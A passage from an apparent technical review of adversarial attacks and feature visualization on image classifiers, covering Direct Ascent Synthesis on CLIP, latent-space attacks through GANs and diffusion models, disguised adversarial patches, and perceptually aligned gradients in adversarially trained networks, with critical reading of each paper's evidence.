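Newer methods still use hand-built priors. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It penalizes total variation and weakens high frequencies in the gradient. *VITAL* (2025) uses more information from real images by matching the distribution of the network's internal features to that of 50 reference images.

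### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, applied the idea of shared coarse variables to attacks on CLIP, adapting it from an earlier defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. They write the perturbation as a sum of layers at many resolutions:

P = U₁(P₁) + … + U₂₂₄(P₂₂₄)

Here Pᵣ is a picture of r × r pixels and Uᵣ enlarges it to 224 × 224. The search adjusts all the layers at once. The 1 × 1 layer is a single colour, like c in the four-pixel example, but shared by 50,176 pixels. With a layer at every whole-number resolution, the search adjusts about 11.3 million numbers to describe 150,528 pixel values. The sum favours coarse structure but can still produce any image, including static, because the 224 × 224 layer can do so alone.

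CLIP represents images and texts as vectors, and the attack changes an image so that its vector points in the same direction as the vector of a chosen description. At each step, Fort and Whitaker shift the image at random by up to 56 pixels, a quarter of its width, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They attack three CLIP models together, which favours patterns that raise the match between image and description in all three. The method uses no trained image generator and leaves the CLIP models unchanged.

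The resulting pictures show what the text describes. Fort and Whitaker conclude that CLIP contains much of the knowledge needed to generate images, although it was trained only to match images and texts. They also report that the pictures have the 1/f² spectrum of natural images, in which doubling a wave's frequency cuts its power to a quarter. The spectrum is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the pictures themselves, because the sum over resolutions already makes the search favour low frequencies.

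Their ablation gives more direct evidence about the prior. Removing parts of the method produced noise or partial structure, while the full method produced coherent pictures. The sum over resolutions and the random changes worked only together. This fits the behaviour of Fourier coordinates on newer networks, where a bias toward coarse patterns did not stop fine ones from building up.

Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models produced poor pictures for no evident reason. The prior was the same for these models, so the prior alone can't guarantee a good picture. But the failures also weaken the claim that such networks generally contain generative knowledge, unless someone can explain why these models are exceptions.

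### Measurements and a follow-up

The evidence in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* is mainly visual, and selected pictures don't show how often the method succeeds. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, which presents a rival one. They generated pictures for 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, as represented by another network, and lower values are better. They also used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption.

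| Method | FID | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel optimization, one CLIP model | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| Rival method without help from stored photographs | 92.7 | 46.9 |
| Rival method in full | 72.5 | 38.6 |
| GLIDE, a trained image generator | 12.2 | not given |

With one CLIP model, Direct Ascent Synthesis scored worse on FID than an earlier method that optimizes pixels directly. It scored better only with three models, so part of its success seems to come from averaging over models rather than from summing over resolutions. The comparison comes from competitors, and FID does not measure whether a person can name what a picture shows. A high match score also proves little, since direct pixel optimization has by far the best caption match in the same table, which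 D'Orazio and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the target.

Their own method also represents the image with a small network that turns positions into colours. It adjusts the layers that control coarse patterns first and those that control fine detail later. In a test on 1,000 captions, removing this schedule worsened the FID from 107.1 to 185.1, and stripes appeared almost immediately and persisted. The order in which a search adds detail can therefore affect the final picture, as in the toy example with several solutions.

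In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They took the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and searched for an image with a similar representation at that layer. They then asked GPT-5, which played no part in the search, to name what the image showed. Given the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals in images generated from layer 1. Without hints, animals were the only category it recognized consistently.

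When given the hint, GPT-5 recognized about 40% of the animals in the images from layer 10, but almost none in those from layers 15 and 20. The search used the same settings at all three layers, so the prior alone did not produce the animals. The middle layers may still contain a visual idea of an animal that the search failed to find. InternVL 3 8B, another model that accepts images, showed no such drop.

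Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 did, so those images are not recognizable in the sense used here. Other images contained words describing the concept instead of a picture of it. The researchers also suspect that their constraints are sometimes too strict and hide real correspondences between words and images that take a form the prior disfavours.

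## Searching inside an image generator

Hand-built priors favour coarse patterns or natural-looking spectra, but they contain no information about what a dog or a chair looks like. An image generator contains this information because it has learned from photographs. It turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. In a latent attack, the attacker adjusts the code instead of the pixel values, so the search is limited to images that the generator can produce.

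Many latent attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

### The gradient passes through the generator

Write the image as x = G(z), where z is the code. The Jacobian J of the generator is a table of slopes. It has a row for each pixel value and a column for each code number, and each entry gives how fast that pixel value changes as that code number increases. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f(x). A step of size η along this gradient changes the image by about

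Δx ≈ η J Jᵀ ∇f(x)

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* and show that its error shrinks with the square of the step size. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a change of coordinates, with J in place of the fixed matrix W. The wave coordinates used in feature visualization could produce any image, but J usually has far fewer columns than rows. With a code of 128 numbers, the image can move in at most 128 independent directions out of 150,528, and the product J Jᵀ discards the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to all of them.

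In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 5) and real images vary only in the first pixel. If the generator's images also vary only in that direction, (1, 0), then J Jᵀ turns the gradient into (1, 0), which removes the off-manifold part.

Now suppose the generator has learned the data badly and draws images along (0.8, 0.6). Raising the code by 1 raises the score by 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.8, so the image moves by 3.8 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (3.0, 2.3). The generator fixes the line along which the image can move, and the classifier determines only which way it moves and how far. The second pixel accounts for 79% of the rise in the score. Even if the generator were only 10 degrees off the axis, that pixel would account for 47% of the rise, because the classifier is so sensitive to it.

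A real code has many numbers, so the classifier's gradient can select among many directions. But J Jᵀ also gives different weights to the directions it keeps. If a unit of code moves the image three times as far in one direction as in another, and the gradient is equal in both, a search step moves the image nine times as far in the first direction.

### Whether the search stays on the data manifold

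Dombrowski and colleagues looked for counterfactual explanations, which are realistic images close to an original that the classifier puts in a different class. They searched the same way a latent attack does. Most of their experiments used normalizing flows, which are generators that can also turn an image back into its code and have as many code numbers as pixel values. A flow can produce any image, including static, so J Jᵀ removes no direction completely. Whether the search stays near real images depends on how much J Jᵀ shrinks the directions that lead away from them.

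Suppose the first pixel has a standard deviation of 1 across real images and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. A linear flow can match these data by mapping standard normal codes (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0.1z₂). J Jᵀ then multiplies the first component of the gradient by 1 and the second by 0.01, which turns (1, 5) into (1, 0.05).

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. A well-trained flow must place nearly all of its probability in a thin layer around the data manifold, and it can do so only by squeezing code space in the directions across the layer. As the layer's thickness shrinks to zero, so does the factor that multiplies the perpendicular part of the gradient. But real data have some thickness, and a steep enough classifier can offset the squeezing. In the example, a weight of 500 on the second pixel would bring the step back to (1, 5).

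Their theorem for GANs and autoencoders needs the stronger assumption that the generator can produce every image on the data manifold. The generator along (0.8, 0.6) doesn't meet this assumption, because the only image on the manifold it can produce is (0, 0).

They tested the idea on points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. The classifier distinguished the upper half of the helix from the lower half. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for gradient steps in ordinary coordinates and 0.01 for steps in the flow's code.

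Each image search ran until the classifier gave the target class a probability of 99%. To change a handwritten 4 to a 9, the latent search closed the gap at the top without changing the stroke width or slant. It changed mainly the hair when the target was "blond", and brightened the centre of a chest X-ray when the target was an enlarged heart. Searches over pixels for the same targets added unstructured noise. Dombrowski and colleagues also separately trained simpler classifiers, which agreed with the new label significantly more often for the latent results than for the pixel results. This supports the view that the visible changes are real features of the class, although closing the top of a 4 may simply have made it a 9.

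Flows need a lot of memory for large pictures, so Dombrowski and colleagues also used GANs. A GAN cannot compute the code for a given image, so the attacker must first search for a code whose output resembles the photograph. The match is often imperfect. For one face, the generator failed to reproduce an arm properly before the attack began. Comparing the final image with the photograph would therefore mix the generator's errors with the changes made to fool the classifier.

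Steps through latent space can go wrong even when the generator is good. According to *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024), plain gradient steps may reach codes unlike any used in training, from which the generator produces unrealistic images. The paper's method penalizes movement through regions where the generator is uncertain. Distances between codes also do not match distances between the images they produce, according to *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026). Limiting how far the code moves therefore only roughly limits how much the image changes.

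*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that gradient descent in the latent space matches gradient descent on the data manifold, up to terms quadratic in the step size. But the proof assumes the generator maps its codes onto the data manifold. If someone took the line along (0.8, 0.6) to be the manifold, the theorem would hold for that line even though the real images lie on the axis.

### A classifier term plus a prior

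Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, describe these searches in terms of probability. Someone who wants a picture of class c is looking for an image x that is probable given that class. By Bayes' rule,

log P(x | c) = log P(c | x) + log P(x) + constant

The first term on the right comes from the classifier. The second is the log-prior, which is high for images that look natural. Nguyen and colleagues climb both terms at once by repeating the step

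x ← x + ε₁ ∇log P(x) + ε₂ ∇log P(c | x) + noise

where the noise has standard deviation ε₃ and makes the results more varied. An ordinary adversarial search sets ε₁ and ε₃ to zero, so nothing holds it near natural images.

In the two-pixel example, this formula and the Jacobian give the same answer. Let the prior be a bell curve centred on (0, 0) with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and treat the score x₁ + 5x₂ as the classifier's log-probability. The sum to maximize is then

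x₁ + 5x₂ − x₁²/2 − x₂²/0.02

It peaks at (1, 0.05), which is also the result of multiplying the gradient by J Jᵀ. The two agree exactly when the generator is linear and its codes follow a standard normal distribution, because J Jᵀ is then the covariance matrix of the generated images. With a deep generator, they agree approximately.

Nguyen and others had already searched over codes for feature visualization in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from 4,096 features inside AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. The later paper rewrites that search, for a code h, as

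h ← (1 − λ)h + ε₂ ∇ log P(c | G(h))

The factor 1 − λ shrinks the code h slightly at each step, which amounts to a Gaussian prior over codes. The gradient with respect to h passes through the generator's Jacobian.

When Nguyen and colleagues attached the same generator to a classifier of places, the generator produced images of ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, even though it had been trained only on ImageNet. A classifier's gradient can therefore guide a generator to scenes outside its training categories, perhaps by combining parts it had already learned to generate.

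One weakness of the method was that searches from different starting points often produced nearly the same image. For the unit that detects "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the result was nearly always a close-up of a single plant against green. It resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most strongly, while random photographs of cardoons were far more varied. A viewer would learn what activates the unit most, but little about the range of images that activate it.

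To get more variety, Nguyen and colleagues added a learned prior. They trained a network R to remove noise of standard deviation σ, and used the approximation

∇log P(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The difference between the cleaned image and the original points towards more natural images. This prior modelled photographs poorly when applied directly to pixels. Versions that applied it to the codes, using the generator and feature extractor together as the denoiser, produced varied pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The search also worked better when Nguyen and colleagues set ε₁ and ε₂ separately. With unequal weights, the search no longer samples from the distribution in Bayes' rule, so the formula helps explain what the terms do but doesn't describe the results exactly.

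### Feature-level patches against an ImageNet classifier

Casper and colleagues made their patch of coloured balls by combining averaging over transformations with BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of ImageNet classes. They usually targeted ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They mostly changed BigGAN's internal activations, though slight changes to its input code also helped.

The search looks for the change δ to these activations that minimizes

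E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))]

Here x is a source image, t is a random transformation and l is a random location. A builds the attacked image from x, t, l and δ, and C is the classifier's output for that image. L is minus the log-probability of the target class y, and R is a penalty on how the attack looks. The average is over x, t and l, as it was for the toaster patch.

They built the attacked image in several ways. In a *patch* attack, BigGAN generates a square that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The transformations for patches were colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective. In a *region* attack, BigGAN generates the whole picture. The attacker replaces a square block of activations across all channels of one layer, and the remaining layers finish the image. These layers blend the new content into its surroundings, which doesn't happen with a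 pasted patch.

A *generalized patch* is made from a region attack. Casper and colleagues compared the images before and after the change, smoothed the differences and kept the 10% of pixels that had changed most. They could then cut out this irregular shape and paste it anywhere. Plain patches generally worked best. A fourth kind of attack changed a quarter of the channels across the whole image and mostly altered textures. It was easy to make for a single image but hard to make universal.

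For many attacks they also wanted a disguise, meaning that the patch should clearly show something other than the target class. They used the penalty

R(a) = λ₁TV(a) + λ₂L_D(p) + λ₃H(C′(p)) − λ₄L(C′(p), y)

where p is the patch taken out of the attacked image a and enlarged. TV is total variation, and every version of the attack includes it. L_D is high when BigGAN's discriminator judges the patch to be fake. H is the entropy of the answer that an auxiliary classifier C′ gives for the patch. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally, so this term favours patches that look like one definite thing. The last term lowers the penalty when C′ gives the target class a low probability.

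In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, R acts as a negative log-prior, and the generator adds its own restriction. This prior is tailored to the attack, since its last term penalizes patches that resemble the target class. If a disguised patch shows no trace of that class, this penalty is part of the reason. Casper and colleagues left out the disguise terms when they used patches to design their copy/paste tests.

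For C′ they used adversarially trained classifiers because these gave more readable disguises than ordinary ones, though they report no figures for this. So a third network, besides the generator and the classifier under attack, helped shape what people see in the patches.

### Seven versions of the attack

Casper and colleagues compared seven ways of making a universal patch. The full method used the generator and all three disguise terms. One version dropped only the generator, three each dropped one disguise term, and another kept the generator but dropped all three terms. The last dropped both the generator and the terms, which left a pixel-by-pixel attack like that of Brown and colleagues. All seven kept the total-variation penalty and the random transformations, and started from an image generated by BigGAN.

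For each of the seven versions, Casper and colleagues made patches for random target classes until they had 250 that ResNet50 did not label as the target when given the patch alone. They averaged each patch's target-class confidence over 100 source images. The pixel-by-pixel attack was the least effective of the seven and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. The researchers also judged that its patches had finer patterns and less coherent objects than two sets made with the generator. Some of the pixel-by-pixel patches faintly resembled an object, which the researchers attributed to the starting image.

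Every version averaged over the same transformations, so this is good evidence that such averaging alone does not make a patch coherent. The poor attack performance is more surprising, because a search over pixels can in principle find any patch that the generator can produce. A likely explanation, as with wave coordinates, is that the generator makes good patches easier to find. The selection of patches may also have contributed, because a strong pixel patch would have been excluded from the comparison if ResNet50 recognized the patch alone as the target.

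As baselines, Casper and colleagues pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class as patches, which gave a mean target confidence of 0.0024, and random crops from the centres of such photographs, which gave 0.0018. As with the toaster patch, an ordinary likeness to the target class cannot explain the effect.

The evidence on realism is weaker. Casper and colleagues measured it by how confidently Inception-v3 assigned each patch to its disguise class, and the full method and the version without the discriminator term scored best. This is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, because patterns that fool one classifier often fool another. The only people who rated the patches were the researchers, who found the full method the most convincing but acknowledged that the disguises were imperfect.

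### Printed patches and unfamiliar classifiers

To test the patches physically, Casper and colleagues made 100 more with the full method and printed the 10 that had worked best. They photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Over the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, which was lower than in digital images, but by less than half. The standard deviation was 0.318, about as large as the mean, so the patches must have worked very unevenly. These results cover only the best tenth of the patches, so they don't show how well a typical patch would work.

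They also optimized patches against a group of other classifiers and tested them on ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction raised the target class's average confidence above 0.1. This is a modest result for an attack, but it suggests that some patches show features that several classifiers share. However, the group included two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, which may have made the transfer easier.

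The method becomes less reliable as the attacker adds requirements. Patches that must be universal, robust to transformations and disguised all at once take longer to make and need more screening. Casper and colleagues expect the quality of the generator to ultimately limit the method.

### Coarse and fine changes

The visible effect of a latent attack also depends on which layers of the generator it perturbs. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, perturbed the activations of many layers of BigGAN and restricted some searches to particular groups of layers. Changes in early layers tended to alter shapes and scenery, and changes in late layers altered texture and fine detail.

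Dunn and colleagues' attack starts with a tight limit on the size of the perturbation and relaxes it a little after every step, until the classifier gives a randomly chosen target label. It scales each activation's change to that activation's usual variation. The classifier labelled an image of a volcano "goldfish" after the attack darkened the sky and added erupting lava. It labelled a mountain tent "Norwich terrier" after the attack flattened the mountains and added a rock that Dunn and colleagues describe as suspiciously dog-shaped. The lava is recognizable, and the rock may also resemble its target, but the people who wrote these descriptions knew the target labels.

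A human labeller who did not know the study's purpose checked each picture, and Dunn and colleagues discarded those that no longer showed their original class. They attacked two ordinary classifiers and two versions of ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training on small pixel changes. The table gives the average size of the perturbation that produced the target label. Sizes are comparable only within a column, where a higher number means a more robust classifier.

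| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained (L2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained (L∞) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on pixels is counterproductive against such changes. Their figures support this only for changes to the first six layers, where the adversarially trained versions were fooled by changes about a third as large as those ordinary ResNet50 withstood. When the attack could change all layers, adversarial training made ResNet50 more than eight times as robust, and it helped even more against changes to the last six layers.

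They suggest that adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore fine texture and rely on larger features, which can also mislead it. That fits the pattern in the table. However, the adversarially trained versions were also less accurate on ordinary photographs (55–58%, against 76% for the ordinary ResNet50), and a generally weaker classifier might be easier to fool with a change of shape.

The sizes are also not true minimums. An attacker with access to all layers could choose to change only the middle six, so the smallest perturbation in the first column should never be larger than the one in the third. It is larger for three of the four classifiers, for example 36 against 22 for EfficientNet. Either the search failed to find the smallest changes, or the discarded cases distorted the averages. The large gaps between classifiers are probably real, but the smaller ones are weak evidence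 of a difference.

For ordinary ResNet50, letting the search adjust all layers gave the same figure as letting it adjust the middle six, so access to the early layers, where it could have changed large features of the image, made no difference. Searching inside a generator therefore does not guarantee changes that a person would describe as an object or a shape. If the attacker can adjust later layers, small changes of detail will often fool an ordinary classifier before larger changes are needed.

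Casper and colleagues later trained on the latent attacks themselves. They took five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, and built sets of 1,024 images, half of them attacked. Training raised the classifier's accuracy by 42 percentage points on average. Telling two classes apart is much easier than telling 1,000 apart, but the result shows that latent attacks leave regularities that a classifier can learn to handle.

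### Steering a diffusion model

Latent search also works with generators other than GANs. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) follows the classifier's gradient through any ready-made generator with a compact latent code, and calls the results counterfactual attacks. Diffusion models need a different procedure because they make an image in many steps instead of one.

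*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) describes the partly finished image at time t as

z_t = a_t z₀ + b_t ε

where z₀ is the finished image in compressed form and ε is random noise. In a rectified-flow model, a close relative of diffusion models, a_t is 1 − t and b_t is t. At t = 0.8 the mixture has a weight of 0.2 on the image and 0.8 on the noise. Generation starts near t = 1 and works back to 0. *SCE-LITE-HQ* uses the classifier's gradient to steer this whole path, where a GAN attack adjusts a single code.

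Nguyen and colleagues' formula describes this process well. Their prior step came from a network that removed noise of one strength, whereas a diffusion model removes noise of many strengths in turn. Each denoising step makes the image more natural, and the classifier's gradient moves it towards the target class.

Timing that push is a trade-off, because early in the process the classifier gets a poor estimate of the picture, and by the time the estimate is good, much of the layout has settled. Most classifiers are trained on clean pictures, so they need an estimate of z₀, which the model can get by estimating the noise and subtracting it. In a rectified flow, any error in the noise estimate is multiplied by t/(1 − t) in the estimated picture. This factor is 4 early on, at t = 0.8, and 0.25 later, at t = 0.2.

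The Jacobian argument also applies to diffusion and flow-matching models. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* splits the Jacobian of such a model into separate directions, each with its own stretching factor. Directions with very small factors lead off the data manifold, and the others approximately span its tangent space. As with GANs, this tangent space is the one the generator has learned.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses general-purpose models that take a class name or a text description as input, and reports more realistic results than earlier methods. Some diffusion methods rely on an auxiliary robust classifier for guidance. The paper describes this classifier as a confounder and aims to reduce its influence.

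These diffusion methods edit one image at a time to explain a classifier's decision. The patches of Casper and colleagues had to work on many photographs and at many positions, which is much harder. A realistic edit of a single photograph is not evidence that a diffusion model can produce such patches.

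## Readable gradients in adversarially trained classifiers

Image priors and generators make perturbations readable by restricting the search, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier. Researchers developed adversarial training to make classifiers harder to fool, by training them on images that an attack has just perturbed. They later noticed that when an attacker follows the plain input gradient of such a classifier, with no prior in the search, the image gains visible features of another class. The usual name for this property is perceptually aligned gradients (PAG). Most of the experiments described here date from 2018 to 2023 and used convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

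### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training instead makes the loss small at the worst image nearby:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the goal of an untargeted attack, which is to find the perturbation δ, with norm at most ε, that increases the loss most. The outer minimum fits the weights to images perturbed in this way. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it.

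Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about two of the 255 brightness levels. Each training step starts by adding a small random perturbation to each of 256 photographs. The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each image a distance of 0.5 along it, and scales back any perturbation longer than 3. After seven rounds, it keeps the perturbations fixed and updates the weights once, using the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The next step needs new perturbations because the updated network is vulnerable to different ones. Each step therefore takes about eight gradient computations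 instead of one.

The resulting network classified 35.2% of images correctly under an attack with the same limit, compared with 0.1% for a standard ResNet-50. It classified 57.9% of unperturbed photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed artificial data for which such a loss is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 features that are nearly pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.04 times the label. The mean of these 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 cannot flip the first feature, but can shift the average of the others from 0.04 to −0.04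 times the label, which makes the sign of their mean almost always wrong.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on these data has at most 19% accuracy under the attack. A linear classifier that minimizes the adversarial loss uses only the first feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The proof shows that robustness can require lower accuracy, but not that photographs resemble these data.

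### Gradients and large perturbations

Tsipras and colleagues also displayed input gradients as images, with no processing except scaling and clipping. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. These outlines are recognizable, but they mostly show the object already in the photograph, so they aren't target-like.

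Running PGD with a much higher limit on perturbation size than the one used in training produced more striking pictures. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, groups many ImageNet animals into nine broad classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 limit in training | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| L2 limit for the pictures | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 15 | 40 |

The attack often produced what looked like an example of another class when run on the robust networks, but a noisy version of the original when run on standard networks with the same perturbation limit. The attack only maximized the loss, so its objective did not specify which class would appear.

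With a limit of 40, every pixel value can change, typically by about 10% of the brightness range. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this large can change an image's true class.

PAG has no agreed measure. Researchers usually decide whether a classifier has it by looking at such pictures themselves.

### Making and repairing images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used large perturbations to make images. They trained one robust ResNet-50 for each dataset and generated images with PGD alone, without a generator or a smoothness penalty. To generate an image of a class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to that class's training images, sampled a coarse starting image from it and raised the class score for 60 steps.

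They compared the results with those of BigGAN by FID and by Inception Score, which rewards images that the Inception classifier labels confidently.

| | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | not given |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN but did much worse on the other measure. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the classifier's images raise Inception's confidence because they are essentially adversarial examples, which often affect other networks too. If so, the high Inception Score is weak evidence of realism. The starting images also contributed to the results, because they already had typical colours and a rough layout for the class.

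Still, the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a network can produce recognizable pictures of many classes without being good at telling those classes apart.

Santurkar and colleagues filled in missing squares in photographs by raising the classifier's score for the correct class while penalizing changes outside the square. The repaired images often resembled the originals. Some failures looked plausible but differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong.

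An adversarially trained classifier was also used to enlarge small pictures eightfold. The results had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, of 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement method. This is about 5% less squared error. Because the pictures looked substantially sharper than the bicubic ones but were only slightly more accurate, much of the added detail may have been plausible for the class without matching the original.

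A classifier adversarially trained to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as horses and zebras, can be used to edit a picture of one kind by raising its score for the other. This added or removed stripes when the training used an L2 limit on perturbations. With an L∞ limit, the edit from zebra to horse failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. The failed edit may be more useful for understanding the classifier, because it suggests that the classifier might mistake zebras under blue skies for horses, which could be checked with new photographs.

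### Inverting a network's representation

Engstrom and colleagues studied the representation R(x), the list of activations in the last layer before the class scores. They started from a source image x₁ and used gradient descent to match the representation of a target image x₂, by minimizing

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

With a standard network, the result still looked like the source even though its representation nearly matched the target's, whereas with a robust network it looked like the target. The robust network produced this resemblance from several starting images, and also when the target belonged to a class absent from training.

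They then limited the length of δ. For the standard network, a short perturbation was enough to come close to the target's representation. For the robust network, they needed a limit far above 3, the limit used in training. Resistance to perturbations of length 3 does not guarantee resistance to much longer ones, so the training had also changed the network's behaviour farther from each photograph.

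Engstrom and colleagues also maximized single components of R, as in feature visualization. In robust networks, each component produced much the same recognizable content from different starting images, including noise. They named two components "insect legs" and "long fish", and found the same content in the test photographs that activated these components most. Those photographs are useful evidence because they had not been altered to activate the components.

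Standard networks gave abstract or meaningless patterns. Random shifts and rotations improved the patterns for VGG16, another standard network, but Engstrom and colleagues still judged them much harder to recognize.

Engstrom and colleagues used no prior in the search, so they did not have to separate a prior's influence on the pictures from the network's. This is an advantage for understanding a robust network. But they also describe robust training as a prior on the features that a network learns, so the pictures may reveal little about a standard network trained on the same photographs.

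### Training on noise and on very small perturbations

Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over Gaussian noise, comes with a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the averaged probabilities of the two leading classes. No perturbation with an L2 length below

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, the guaranteed length is 0.64.

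The readable perturbations in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* could have a length of up to 40, more than sixty times the length in this example. With σ = 1, the search tended to produce one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the target class across the image. Even at σ = 0.5, pictures made from scratch often lacked overall coherence, and one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

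The experiments cannot establish that the averaging over noise in smoothing produces these pictures. The researchers smoothed only networks that had already trained on noisy images or undergone a form of adversarial training, and they compared these with an unsmoothed network that had done neither. They did not smooth an ordinary network, which would have isolated the effect of averaging.

Using one noise sample per step instead of 20 made the pictures only slightly less developed. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a search of 300 steps still averages over many samples. The results do show that a classifier can have PAG without adversarial training, since the main experiments used a network trained only with added noise.

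Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, asked how little adversarial training is enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different L∞ limits and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Limit in training | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
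| 1/255 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 |
| 2/255 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 14.4 |
| 4/255 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 27.3 |
| 8/255 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 47.4 |

Even the network trained at 1/255 had gradients that followed the picture's contents. When Aggarwal and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with a limit of 32/255, the perturbed images often resembled another class. For example, a cat came to look like a dog, and a truck like a car.

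They conclude that networks without high robustness can have readable gradients. This is true for perturbations of 8/255, but the network trained at 1/255 still withstood many smaller ones. It got a third of the images right at 4/255, where the ordinary network got almost none. Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the true accuracies may be lower.

Another of their experiments tested how well a network's activations locate an object, which does not depend on how a gradient looks. They used the activations to draw a box around the bird in a photograph, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped well enough with a box drawn in advance. An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 60.4% of photographs. Adversarial training with the smallest of three perturbation limits raised this to 77.9%, but the largest limit gave only 69.9%. Training for more robustness therefore does not always make the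 activations better at locating an object.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

All these experiments made a classifier robust and then looked at its gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried the reverse. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, without showing them any perturbed images, and then measured robustness. For an image x with label y, they minimized

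L(x, y) + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))]

Here f_c is the score for class c, and g_c(x) is a direction that should make x look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly in this direction, whatever its length. The number λ sets the weight of alignment relative to classification.

No dataset contains the right directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest was the difference between x and some picture of class c, such as the average of its training images. A better one came from diffusion models. By Bayes' rule,

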